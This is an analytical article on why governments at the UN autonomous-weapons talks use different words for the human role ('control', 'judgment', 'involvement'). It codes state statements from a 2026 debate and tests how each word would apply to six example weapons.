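# Control, judgment or involvement: why governments choose different words for the human role in autonomous weapons

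## What governments say about humans and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by its operator. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They broadly agree that people must keep some role when these weapons are used, but they disagree on what to call it. Many states use the term human "control", the United States uses human "judgment", and the United Kingdom has written of human "involvement".

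### What the weapon does, and where the person stands

An officer using a gun to guard an air base against small drones might choose which part of the sky it may cover, set it to fire only at objects of a certain size and speed, and switch it on. From then on, the radar scans that sector, and software compares each echo with a stored profile and picks one drone out of several. The gun then fires without anyone approving the shot.

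The gun is an autonomous weapon even though the officer made real decisions beforehand. Under the US military's definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reported when the Pentagon issued it in 2012, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Diplomats in Geneva, who call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" or LAWS, arrived at much the same definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, adds that a weapon still counts when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

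Military writers often sort weapons by where the person stands relative to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the gun finds a drone but waits for the operator to approve that particular target before firing. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody is watching, or nobody could intervene in time. The Pentagon's categories (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous) roughly match these, although Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that people routinely conflate them. By the definition above, the gun is autonomous whenever it can fire without waiting for approval, even if an operator can stop it.

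Direct control means steering or stopping a weapon while it operates. Indirect control means limiting it beforehand, through its design or through restrictions on target types, area or time of use. An officer who sets a gun's sector of fire and then walks away has only indirect control.

The outer limits of the definition are less settled than its core. The version that the expert group adopted in September 2026 covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari argues that the looser wording could cover a distant sensor merely because its data may be used in an attack. The problem hardly arises for one gun on one base, but in a network where different sensors and computers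 contribute to each attack, it is hard to tell which components are part of the weapon, and therefore whose control or judgment is at issue.

### The law that the human has to apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules apply to every attack. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Under precautions in attack, they must take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

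Each rule requires someone to make an assessment, and the GGE's draft places the obligations of IHL on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, "not on machines". With an autonomous weapon, that assessment comes some time before the shot. If the officer at the air base switches the gun on at noon, they have to judge then what will be flying at three o'clock. Much of the argument over wording is about what a person must know, decide or be able to do from the assessment to the shot.

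### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines or blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a decision. At the December 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were primarily responsible for stopping this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). The organisation campaigns for such rules, so it is not a neutral observer, but the outcome shows that the negotiations were blocked.

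The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every state in the treaty, does the detailed work. Its chair from 2024 to 2026, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in September 2026 that there were 128 of them and that the report had to hold "what we collectively can agree to". The remark comes from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Any word the report uses for the human role therefore needs the delegates' collective agreement.

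Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces most of the history, which comes down to six dates:

- 2014: States hold the first of three informal meetings of experts.
- November 2017: The GGE meets for the first time.
- 2019: CCW states endorse guiding principles, among them that IHL applies in full to these weapons and that humans keep responsibility for decisions to use them.
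- 2023: States instruct the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.
- 4 September 2026: The GGE adopts its elements, at a session that ran into the early hours of the 5th by the account in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).
- 21 November 2026: The CCW's Seventh Review Conference decides to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate", as Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported.

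Between 2024 and 2026 the chair circulated successive drafts of the elements, which delegates call the rolling text.

### The formulas

The American wording is the oldest. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, on 21 November 2012 (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012).

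The revised directive of January 2023 kept the phrase, as the U.S. Department of Defense announced, but changed "shall be designed" to "will be designed". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change because "shall" is the usual word for a legal duty, and a Pentagon official attributed it to the department's style guide. Human Rights Watch's stronger criticism is that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it.

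The directive may be about to change again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update, according to a letter that Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent to the defense secretary a week later, and Just Security still described the update as pending in July. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also drafted a defense bill that would write the American formula into law. The bill's wording is a little stronger because it would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, while the directive calls for weapons designed to allow them to do so.

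The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, which put it forward in a 2013 paper on UK policy and asked for such control over each individual attack. Many states took up the phrase. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), report that more than 70 states at the GGE's March 2026 session backed a binding standard, worded either as meaningful human control or in the terms of the rolling text.

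The United Kingdom chose a third word, "involvement". In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry said this could mean real-time supervision or control through operating limits set in advance, so it treats control as one form of involvement.

The rolling text joined two of the nouns, and by December 2025 its wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (UN documents use the British spelling). "Judgement" had been in agreed GGE language for longer than "control". In 2019 the group concluded that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The November 2024 draft put "control" first, in a provision that would have banned the use of LAWS operating without "context-appropriate human control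 and judgement", according to Digital Watch's summary. The December 2025 text reversed the order and replaced the ban with a sentence to the effect that such judgement and control is "needed to ensure" compliance with international law.

The December 2025 draft also listed what states should do to secure this judgement and control:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
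- keep its effects foreseeable by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks it may make on its own;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that it can be deactivated in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Most of this is indirect control. Only the fourth item resembles direct human control, and a self-destruct mechanism would satisfy even that one. The officer at the air base could satisfy much of the list before the gun fired.

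"Judgment" and "control" still appeared together in the final weeks of the GGE's work. Commenting on the draft final report in August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) treated "human judgement and control" as a requirement with practical measures attached. When the GGE finished in September, Türkiye said for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" in the report "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Diplomats call this kind of declaration an interpretive statement, in which a state accepts a text while saying how it understands the words.

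### The noun and its qualifier

Each formula has an operative word (the noun that names the human role) and a qualifier (the adjective or phrase that sets how much of it is required). The table lists these separately and adds a phrase that the US delegation proposed in March 2026, when, according to Mako and Al-Thani, it refused the term "human control".

| Author and date | Qualifier | Operative word |
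|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 and 2023 | "appropriate levels of" | judgment |
| Article 36, 2013 | "meaningful" | control |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | "context-appropriate" | involvement |
| GGE rolling text, December 2025 | "context-appropriate" | judgement and control |
| US delegation, March 2026 | "good faith" | judgement and care |

People also disagree over the qualifiers. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum below which the human role is a sham, though it does not specify that minimum. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" let the extent of the human role vary with the circumstances. Campaigners noticed the difference, and the programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the September 2026 session includes a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

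A disagreement about the qualifier can look like one about the noun. Someone who prefers "meaningful human control" to "appropriate levels of human judgment" may want only a higher minimum, and might accept "meaningful human judgment". Comparing phrases that share a part helps separate the two disagreements. The British phrase and the rolling text have the same qualifier but different nouns. The two American phrases have different qualifiers, but both keep "judgment". So at least in March 2026, the United States was more willing to give up its own adjective than to accept "control", although a single offer in a negotiation is weak evidence of what a government cares about most.

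In ordinary English, "judgment", "control" and "involvement" mean different things. Judgment is a mental act, which an officer can complete before the weapon is switched on. Control is power over what the weapon does. An officer can judge carefully and then lose control because the radio link fails, or have a working stop button and never think about when to press it. Involvement is broader than either, since almost any part in the process might qualify.

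These differences are less clear in the official explanations. Mako and Al-Thani describe the American standard as meaning, in practice, that commanders and operators can still understand a weapon's functions, intervene in them and override them when necessary, which many people would call control. The British explanation of involvement also uses the word "control". Most of the measures in the rolling text for securing "judgement and control" are limits that a commander could set in advance and call an exercise of judgment.

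The United States treats the choice of the noun "control" as a matter of substance. Its delegates told the Group of Governmental Experts in March 2025 and again in March 2026 that existing international humanitarian law does not require the proposed standards of control, and that these standards could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. American officials also hold that no single threshold can suit every weapon and mission, though that objection applies to the qualifier attached to "control" as much as to the word itself. Türkiye did not object to "control" but denied that the word requires constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

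If the American delegates are right, a rule requiring "control" would prohibit some weapon, or some way of using one, that a rule requiring "judgment" would allow. If Türkiye's reading is right, the gun at the air base could keep firing under either rule. Does the choice of word change what is allowed, and if not, why do states argue over it?

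## Who uses which word: counts of statements at the UN talks

The words usually associated with each country come from policy papers and campaign slogans, and they poorly match what delegates say in Geneva. On 1 September 2026, the American delegation welcomed a phrase that begins with "control". That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the British delegation spoke at length about control and judgment but never used the word "involvement", which Denmark, Nigeria and Bangladesh all used.

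Researchers and campaigners have classified state positions several times since 2020, mostly by what states want (a ban, a treaty or no new law) or how they define the weapon. Few looked closely at which word states use for the human role.

### Sorting states by definition and by position

The study with the clearest method, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022), covers twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020: ten from states, one from the ICRC and one from NATO. It includes a definition if the state had endorsed it or if it appeared in an official document. Four features recur in the definitions: autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of use.

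The thresholds for calling a weapon autonomous differed greatly. The American definition covers even weapons that an operator can override. France's 2016 definition required a total absence of human supervision, and France said in its paper that such weapons did not yet exist. China's 2018 definition required that nobody be able to stop the weapon once it had started. The British definition required a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine could do at the time.

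These thresholds affect which weapons a call for "human control" would cover. Under China's 2018 definition, an air-defence gun with an off switch is not a lethal autonomous weapon, so a rule requiring human control over such weapons would not apply to it. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that the French definition treats autonomy as the lack of control. They argue that the two should be kept separate, since a system can work without intervention and still be under some form of human control.

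The sample covers only ten states and is dated. By September 2026, states were amending a single shared definition and arguing over whether to use the term "force" or "lethal force" and whether to write that a weapon's components "operate together" or "can operate together".

Early surveys of states' positions looked for areas of agreement and found them. Human Rights Watch reviewed country positions in 2020, when 30 states were calling for a ban, and reported strong interest or convergence on retaining human control at every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019. A year later, *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), examined the proposals states had made at the expert group's September 2020 meeting. Among the states that favoured new law, it found broad agreement that people must have a part in any use of force, and frequent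 proposals to ban weapons that lack "meaningful human control". Limiting the finding to states that already wanted new law makes agreement easier to find.

Two studies from 2023 seem to contradict each other. Qerimi's *Controlling lethal autonomous weapons systems* examined the publicly available positions of UN member states, grouped them by type with the arguments behind each, and found them "far from unified". Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published *Convergences in state positions on human control*, which found much common ground in what states understand by "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate" human control or involvement, despite their different phrasing.

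Both findings could be right, since states may disagree on what to do about autonomous weapons while having similar ideas of what a responsible operator does. But the second study grouped "control" with "involvement" and looked for what they share, so it is poor evidence on whether the choice between them matters.

The material for 2024 is more uniform because states were all responding to the same General Assembly resolution. The UN Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), gathered their written submissions, and Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024) summarised each one. Twelve submissions mentioned the need to prohibit systems that target people, and many states wanted to drop "lethal" from the name of the weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (February 2025), Perrin and Zamani used the Secretary-General's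 report to divide states into "prohibitionists", "dualists" and "traditionalists", who consider existing international law adequate. They list Israel, the United States and Russia as the leading traditionalists.

The most quoted numbers come from Automated Decision Research's database of state positions. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a reference guide published in April, reported 129 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided. In January 2026, *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) reported 127 in favour, 12 against and 53 undecided. The drop of two in support may reflect a shorter list of countries, since the first set of figures adds up to 195 and the second to 192.

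Fleck also describes the 127 states as supporters of a ban. But according to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*, the team tracks support for "a legally binding instrument", which could permit many autonomous weapons under conditions. The team belongs to a campaign that wants a treaty, so the borderline cases call for care, although most of the twelve opponents have made their opposition clear.

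Support has clearly grown on the narrower question of whether to negotiate. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules, but called the group's final report "significantly watered down".

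These figures don't show which word a government prefers, because a state can want a treaty and care little whether the text says "control" or "judgment". Finding out requires reading the statements.

### One day's debate, coded

On 1 September 2026 the expert group spent most of the day on paragraphs 35 to 38 of its draft report, which deal with the human role. The chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" because some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". The new order makes "human" apply only to "judgement", when before it could apply to both nouns. According to a second new sentence, human beings exercise the control directly or indirectly.

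The United Nations transcript of the morning session lists 23 states that spoke on these paragraphs, and another 25 spoke in the afternoon. The count includes the United States and Switzerland once each, although both spoke twice. It excludes the European Union, the ICRC, two campaign organisations and two academic institutions, which also spoke but are not states.

The table below sorts the 48 states by what they said about the two phrases. Using a phrase does not by itself count as preferring it. The table divides states that preferred the older phrase into those that showed some willingness to accept the newer one, usually with conditions, and those that showed none. Supporting an amendment by Ireland counts as willingness, because the amendment kept the new order and strengthened the sentence after it.

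| Stated preference | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers "human judgement and control", no sign of accepting the other | China, Cuba, Egypt, South Africa, Sri Lanka | 5 |
| Prefers "human judgement and control", open to the other | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Pakistan, Panama, Portugal, Spain | 16 |
| Accepts either, or accepts the newer phrase without stating a preference | Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Ecuador, India, Peru, Russia, Sweden | 8 |
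| Prefers "control and human judgement" | Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 6 |
| Speaks on the paragraphs but takes no position on the order | Armenia, Bangladesh, Cameroon, Czechia, Finland, France, Mali, Nigeria, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | 13 |

Twenty-one states preferred the older phrase and six preferred the newer one. However, 30 states liked the newer phrase or were open to it, and only five gave no sign of accepting it. An accurate report of the debate could therefore emphasize either opposition to the change or openness to it, depending on which count it used.

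The states disagreed about which nouns the adjective "human" should modify. The American delegate welcomed the new word order partly because the group had never agreed on the term "human control". A program that scored each state by the first noun in its preferred phrase would have misclassified the United States as a supporter of "control" and Egypt as a supporter of "judgement".

The result also doesn't match the typologies. Of Perrin and Zamani's three leading traditionalists, Israel and the United States preferred the newer phrase, while Russia offered amendments that would work with either phrase. China, which wanted "human control" at the core of the paragraph, ended up backing the older phrase, as did Cuba and Egypt.

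Some of the coding is debatable. Austria, Brazil and Pakistan objected to the new order and then spoke well of Ireland's amendment, perhaps only because of its second half. Counting them in the first row would raise its total from five to eight. Sweden supported "human judgment and control" and also welcomed the chair's suggestions, without mentioning the order, so a stricter coder might move it up a row. Cameroon, Finland and France said nothing about the order but could support the chair's text as it stood, so a more generous coder would count them as accepting the newer phrase.

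The transcript also contains errors, because speech-recognition software produced it, and the United Nations does not treat it as an official record. Mexico is recorded as accepting "controlled human judgement", which is almost certainly "control and human judgement". Belgium is recorded as supporting an Irish proposal in which judgment and control are "enforced", but "inverted" would make much more sense. Part of Cuba's proposed wording is missing, although its request to return to the older phrase is clear.

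One speech can be compared with a written version, published by Human Rights Watch (2026). In the written version, the draft emphasises "the role of humans in the use of force", while the transcript has "the role of human control, the role of humans in the use of force". The speaker may have slipped and corrected herself, but a search for "human control" would find a mention that is not in the written version. Elsewhere, the transcript has "target admission parameters" instead of "target and mission parameters". Errors like these distort automatic word counts more than they obscure which side a state is on, which they rarely do because most delegates explain their preference over several sentences.

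Positions also moved within days. At a later meeting, Ireland called a revised text "carefully balanced" and a solid basis for fulfilling the group's mandate, according to the United Nations transcript. Three days after the debate, the group adopted its report by consensus (United Nations, 2026), so even the five states in the first row did not block the final text. Türkiye's closing statement quotes the report's references to "control and human judgment", which suggests that the newer word order survived.

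### Where counting words goes wrong

The coded table suggests a possible motive for the choice of phrase. All six states that preferred the newer phrase are on the list of twelve opponents that Fleck took from the campaign's database, and none of the 21 states that preferred the older phrase is. Of the other six opponents, India and Russia would accept either phrase, and Belarus, Estonia, North Korea and Poland did not speak on these paragraphs.

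That strong pattern would fit a worry about new legal duties, but it would fit alliance loyalty or military interest about as well. The six are the United States and five of its allies or close partners, and all have advanced armed forces. The simplest alliance explanation is less convincing because nine other NATO members preferred the older phrase. Beyond that, the count can't show which explanation is right, and delegates may not state all their reasons publicly.

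Translation can hide differences in meaning. The French *contrôle* can mean checking or inspection, as in a passport check, and the Russian *kontrol'* has a similar range. A French-speaking delegate who asks for *contrôle humain* may mean something closer to supervision than to direct operation of the weapon, but an English transcript will say "human control". The written submissions of 2024 have the same problem, because states sent them in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. Stop Killer Robots warned that its summaries might contain minor inaccuracies from translation and were too short to include every nuance. Spain's delegate said in the September debate that some delegations interpret the word "control" differently.

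A count also depends on whose words are treated as the state's. HLS PILAC's *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, from a Harvard programme on the law of armed conflict, includes both formal statements in international forums and the views of agents who at least appear able to speak for their state. Taddeo and Blanchard had to use a definition from Canada's defence department because Canada had no official one. They also found that the United Kingdom had adopted NATO's definition while keeping two earlier ones of its own, so a coder could correctly assign it three positions.

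Most states gave no view on the word order that day. The chair put the group's size at 128 in September, so at least 80 members did not comment. They could have agreed, been indifferent, had a small delegation with other meetings to attend, or relied on a group that had already spoken for them.

Group statements create the opposite problem, double counting. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement on behalf of 39 treaty parties, listed by name in its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Twenty-three of them also spoke for themselves in the debate of 1 September 2026, so pooling the two sessions would count them twice. It would also hide the fact that none of the 23 is at either end of the table. Fourteen preferred the older phrase but were open to the other, six would accept either, and three took no position on the order.

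A bloc's statement is even harder to count. The African Group had said the day before the debate that human judgment comes before control and informs it. Of the five African states that spoke on 1 September, only Egypt and South Africa asked for the older phrase, "human judgement and control", while Cameroon, Mali and Nigeria took no position on the order. Crediting the group's view to every African state would therefore add many states that did not ask for that phrase. Pakistan cited the African Group's point as a reason for putting "judgement" first. Japan agreed with the point but supported the newer phrase.

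The most serious difficulty is that a state can insist on "control" and mean little by it. Russia said that humans must exercise judgment and control over these weapons, but that each state should decide the specific methods. It also wanted to delete the words tying that control to the anticipated effects of an attack. China asked for human control to be the core of the paragraph but objected to listing limits on the scale, duration and geographical scope of an operation.

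The United States, which rejects the term "human control", proposed that the list of measures include ways to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", to the extent feasible. It also opposed the draft's rule requiring a human to authorise substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters. A count of the word "control" would rank Russia and China as stricter than the United States. But the American proposal might well require more in the case of the officer with the air-defence gun, who would need a way to stop the gun after switching it on, where feasible.

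## Whether the three words permit different weapons

A government's preferred word is a poor guide to what it would accept, so it is better to test whether a rule based on each word would allow particular weapons. The test requires conditions for each word that a weapon can meet or fail. Governments have not agreed on such conditions, but their explanations are detailed enough to draw some up.

### What each word would require

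In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on 1 September 2026, the ICRC gave the clearest account of control. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Paragraph 32 of the draft report, which the ICRC cited in its August comments, already prohibited using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. On this lenient reading, an officer has control if they can foresee what the weapon will do and have limited its targets, area and running time beforehand.

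Human Rights Watch reads the word more strictly. In a statement on the rolling text of May 2025, it argued that people should exercise control at the time of the attack and "not long before". It added that how meaningful a kill switch is depends on how much time an operator has to use it, and that preset limits become less effective the further ahead someone sets them. On this reading, a person must also be able to stop the weapon until it strikes, and have enough time to do so.

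For judgment, the American delegation listed three measures it considers always necessary: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects (including expected civilian harm), and limiting that harm. The last is already a form of control. The other two require only that a responsible person weigh the expected effects before switching the weapon on. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the American requirement does not mean a human in the loop. Under a strict reading, a person would have to judge the particular attack at roughly the moment it happens. Human Rights Watch argues that proportionality requires this because the surroundings of an attack can change quickly.

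Involvement is the hardest of the three words to define. Denmark's delegate said in September that using an autonomous weapon always requires "some form of human involvement". Taken alone, that phrase could cover anyone who designed, tested or launched the weapon. Bangladesh did not want involvement to become "merely remote or procedural". Belgium gave an example of the problem, in which a weapon proposes a major change to its own mission and an employee of the manufacturer approves it. The employee is involved but is not conducting the operation. Under a strict condition, someone responsible for the operation must therefore supervise the weapon or set its limits for that mission. Those are the two forms of involvement that the British policy of 2022 accepts.

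| Word | Lenient condition | Strict condition |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A person can foresee the effects and has limited them beforehand | The same person can also stop the weapon in time |
| Judgment | A person has weighed the expected effects before activation | A person weighs the particular attack at about the time it happens |
| Involvement | A person takes part somewhere in the weapon's life cycle | A person responsible for the operation supervises the weapon or sets its limits |

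These conditions separate control from judgment, which many delegates combine. When Norway explains why it wants "human control", for instance, it includes both the judgments that IHL requires and the power to apply them to the weapon. Control defined this way is necessarily stricter than judgment, because it contains judgment, so the test has to separate the two to find out what each word contributes.

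### Six weapons

The answers depend on the details, so each case needs a few assumptions.

- **A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode.** It fires at incoming missiles, and a sailor watches and can switch it off. The American Phalanx is an example.
- **An anti-radar loitering munition.** It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy has done this since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. Here, nobody can contact it after launch.
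- **A drone that finishes its attack after jamming.** An operator picks the target on a screen, the enemy jams the radio link, and software completes the attack. The Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight path after losing the signal.
- **A border sentry gun.** It covers a fenced strip closed to civilians and fires at anyone who enters. A guard watching by camera can stop it, but it does not wait for approval.
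- **A sea mine.** It lies armed for a month, out of contact, and explodes when a ship with a certain acoustic profile passes.
- **A swarm of drones.** It searches a large populated district for a day, attacking any armoured vehicle it finds, also out of contact.

Several of these weapons are old. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-class munitions among weapons that can attack under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

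Each cell in the grid below gives two answers, the first for the lenient condition and the second for the strict one. "Yes" means a rule using the word would allow the weapon. The answers follow from the conditions above and are not any government's official position.

| Weapon | Control | Judgment | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | yes / no | yes / no | yes / yes |
| Anti-radar munition | yes / no | yes / no | yes / yes |
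| Drone after jamming | yes / no | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Border sentry gun | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / yes |
| Sea mine | doubtful / no | yes / no | yes / yes |
| Swarm, one day | no / no | yes / no | yes / yes |

Whether a weapon is permitted depends more on the qualifier than on the noun. Going from the lenient to the strict condition changes the answer for four of the six weapons under "control" and for five under "judgment". Swapping "control" for "judgment" at the same level of strictness changes the answer in only four of twelve comparisons: the mine and the swarm on the lenient conditions, and the jammed drone and the sentry gun on the strict ones. "Involvement" excludes none of the six weapons on either condition, so a rule using that word could restrict weapons only through its qualifier or the surrounding text.

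The ship's gun shows how the qualifier works. A lenient reading of any of the three words would permit it, because the captain can foresee what it will shoot at and weigh the risks before turning it on. But a missile may arrive within seconds. Singapore's delegate cited air defence in September and doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in so short a time. A person could not weigh each shot either. A strict rule would therefore ban the gun's automatic mode, whether it required "control" or "judgment".

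A person chose the drone's particular target and weighed the attack, but can't call it off once jamming cuts the link. The guard can call off the sentry gun's attack, but nobody has to consider whether the person at the fence is a soldier, a lost farmer or someone trying to surrender. A strict rule about control would ban the drone and allow the gun, and a strict rule about judgment would do the opposite.

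To be workable, strict control also needs a point after which it is no longer required. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can abort the attack, and an artillery shell reaches it on firing. If jamming starts two seconds before impact, the drone is much like a shell, but if it starts twenty minutes before, a bus may have parked beside the target in the meantime. The delegate added that onboard software could still abort an attack after human control had ended, though it would have to recognise the bus to protect it.

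The mine and the swarm are the best evidence that the choice of noun matters by itself. A naval officer can study the shipping traffic, conclude in good faith that the mine will probably hit only warships, and still not know what will pass it three weeks later. That officer has exercised judgment, whether or not anyone can foresee and limit the mine's effects. Probably no one can foresee and limit the effects of the swarm in a populated district.

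Even so, a government that got "judgment" into the text would gain less from these two cases than the grid suggests. The ban in paragraph 32 does not depend on either word, and the ICRC holds that existing IHL already requires control over effects. If the ICRC is right, a state could not lawfully use the swarm in the populated district under any of the three words. The choice of word would matter most where lawyers disagree about what IHL already requires.

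Some of these answers change under different assumptions. The swarm might meet the lenient condition for control if it were hunting warships in open ocean, far from civilian traffic, and might meet the strict one too if it also had a reliable radio link. The sentry gun would fail the lenient condition beside a busy market because nobody could foresee whom it would shoot. The sea mine may fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, since a simple mine that reacts to any large metal hull arguably doesn't "identify" or "select" a target at all.

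Human Rights Watch distrusts this kind of reasoning from context. In the 2025 statement, it recalled that defenders of cluster munitions often said the weapons would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but that states that had them then repeatedly used them in cities and towns. On this view, a weapon passing a test in a favourable setting is poor evidence of how armies will use it. The objection applies equally to all three words, and limiting where the weapon may operate would address it better than choosing a different word.

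### Control without judgment

Israel's Lavender system is a serious counterexample to the common assumption that control is the strictest of the three standards, leaving the least to the machine because a human approves every target. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used in Geneva, since it recommended people as targets and human operators authorised the strikes. In the Lieber Institute post on the American position, Mako and Al-Thani write that it generated tens of thousands of potential targets early in the Gaza war, that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before approving it, and that the reported error rate was 10 percent. These figures are secondhand and give little indication of what operators knew before those twenty seconds began.

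If these figures are roughly right, one operator could approve 180 targets in an hour, and about 18 of those would be mistakes if the operator caught none of the errors. The operators had direct control, because nothing would happen until they agreed, whereas the guard with the sentry gun lacks that power. But they had little opportunity for judgment, because twenty seconds is hardly enough to check an identification, find out who else is in the building and weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage.

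A defender of "control" can reply that nobody has meaningful control over something they do not understand, and that an operator who is unaware of the errors can't foresee the effects. That is reasonable, but it relies on the word "meaningful" to require judgment, because a person with a button would have "control" even without understanding the weapon.

"Judgment" doesn't clearly prevent the problem either. By the same account, commanders accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member, and substantially more for senior commanders. An official could call setting those limits an exercise of judgment, made once for thousands of strikes. Mako and Al-Thani, who are fairly sympathetic to the flexibility of the American standard, conclude that "appropriate levels of human judgment" can erode into nominal oversight when operators have too many targets to handle. Their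 remedies include minimum review protocols, which could set how long an operator must spend on a target or what they must check, and which a government could adopt under either word.

### What the American and British rules require

An official procedure backs the American standard, so its effect doesn't depend only on how a diplomat might read the word. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, requires two senior reviews of many autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding, when troops receive the weapon for operational use. Three officials must approve each time, or the military may not develop or field the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary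 for acquisition in the second.

Before development, the officials verify seven points. Among other things, the design must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request more input from the operator.

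Before fielding, the officials check seven more points, this time against evidence. Tests must have shown that the weapon, its interface and the training allow for human judgment. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review at the first stage and a full one at the second.

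Several of these are in effect conditions of control. A swarm that could not keep to a set area and time would fail the American test, even though its operative word is "judgment". However, the directive does not define an appropriate level of judgment, so two sets of officials could set different levels. It does define "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and it explicitly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

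Whether each of the six weapons would get a senior review depends mostly on how it is used. Mines fall outside the directive. The ship's gun would normally be exempt from review as a supervised defensive system, and the jammed drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator chose its target. A new American anti-radar munition like the Harpy would need both reviews. So would the sentry gun, because the defensive exemption covers weapons aimed at equipment, not people. The ship's gun and the drone must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but this is checked through the ordinary acquisition system instead of by the three officials.

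The swarm would need review too, unless it counted as semi-autonomous. To count, an operator must have selected individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The directive excludes general classes of target and even a particular model of tank, so a swarm sent after any armoured vehicle would need review.

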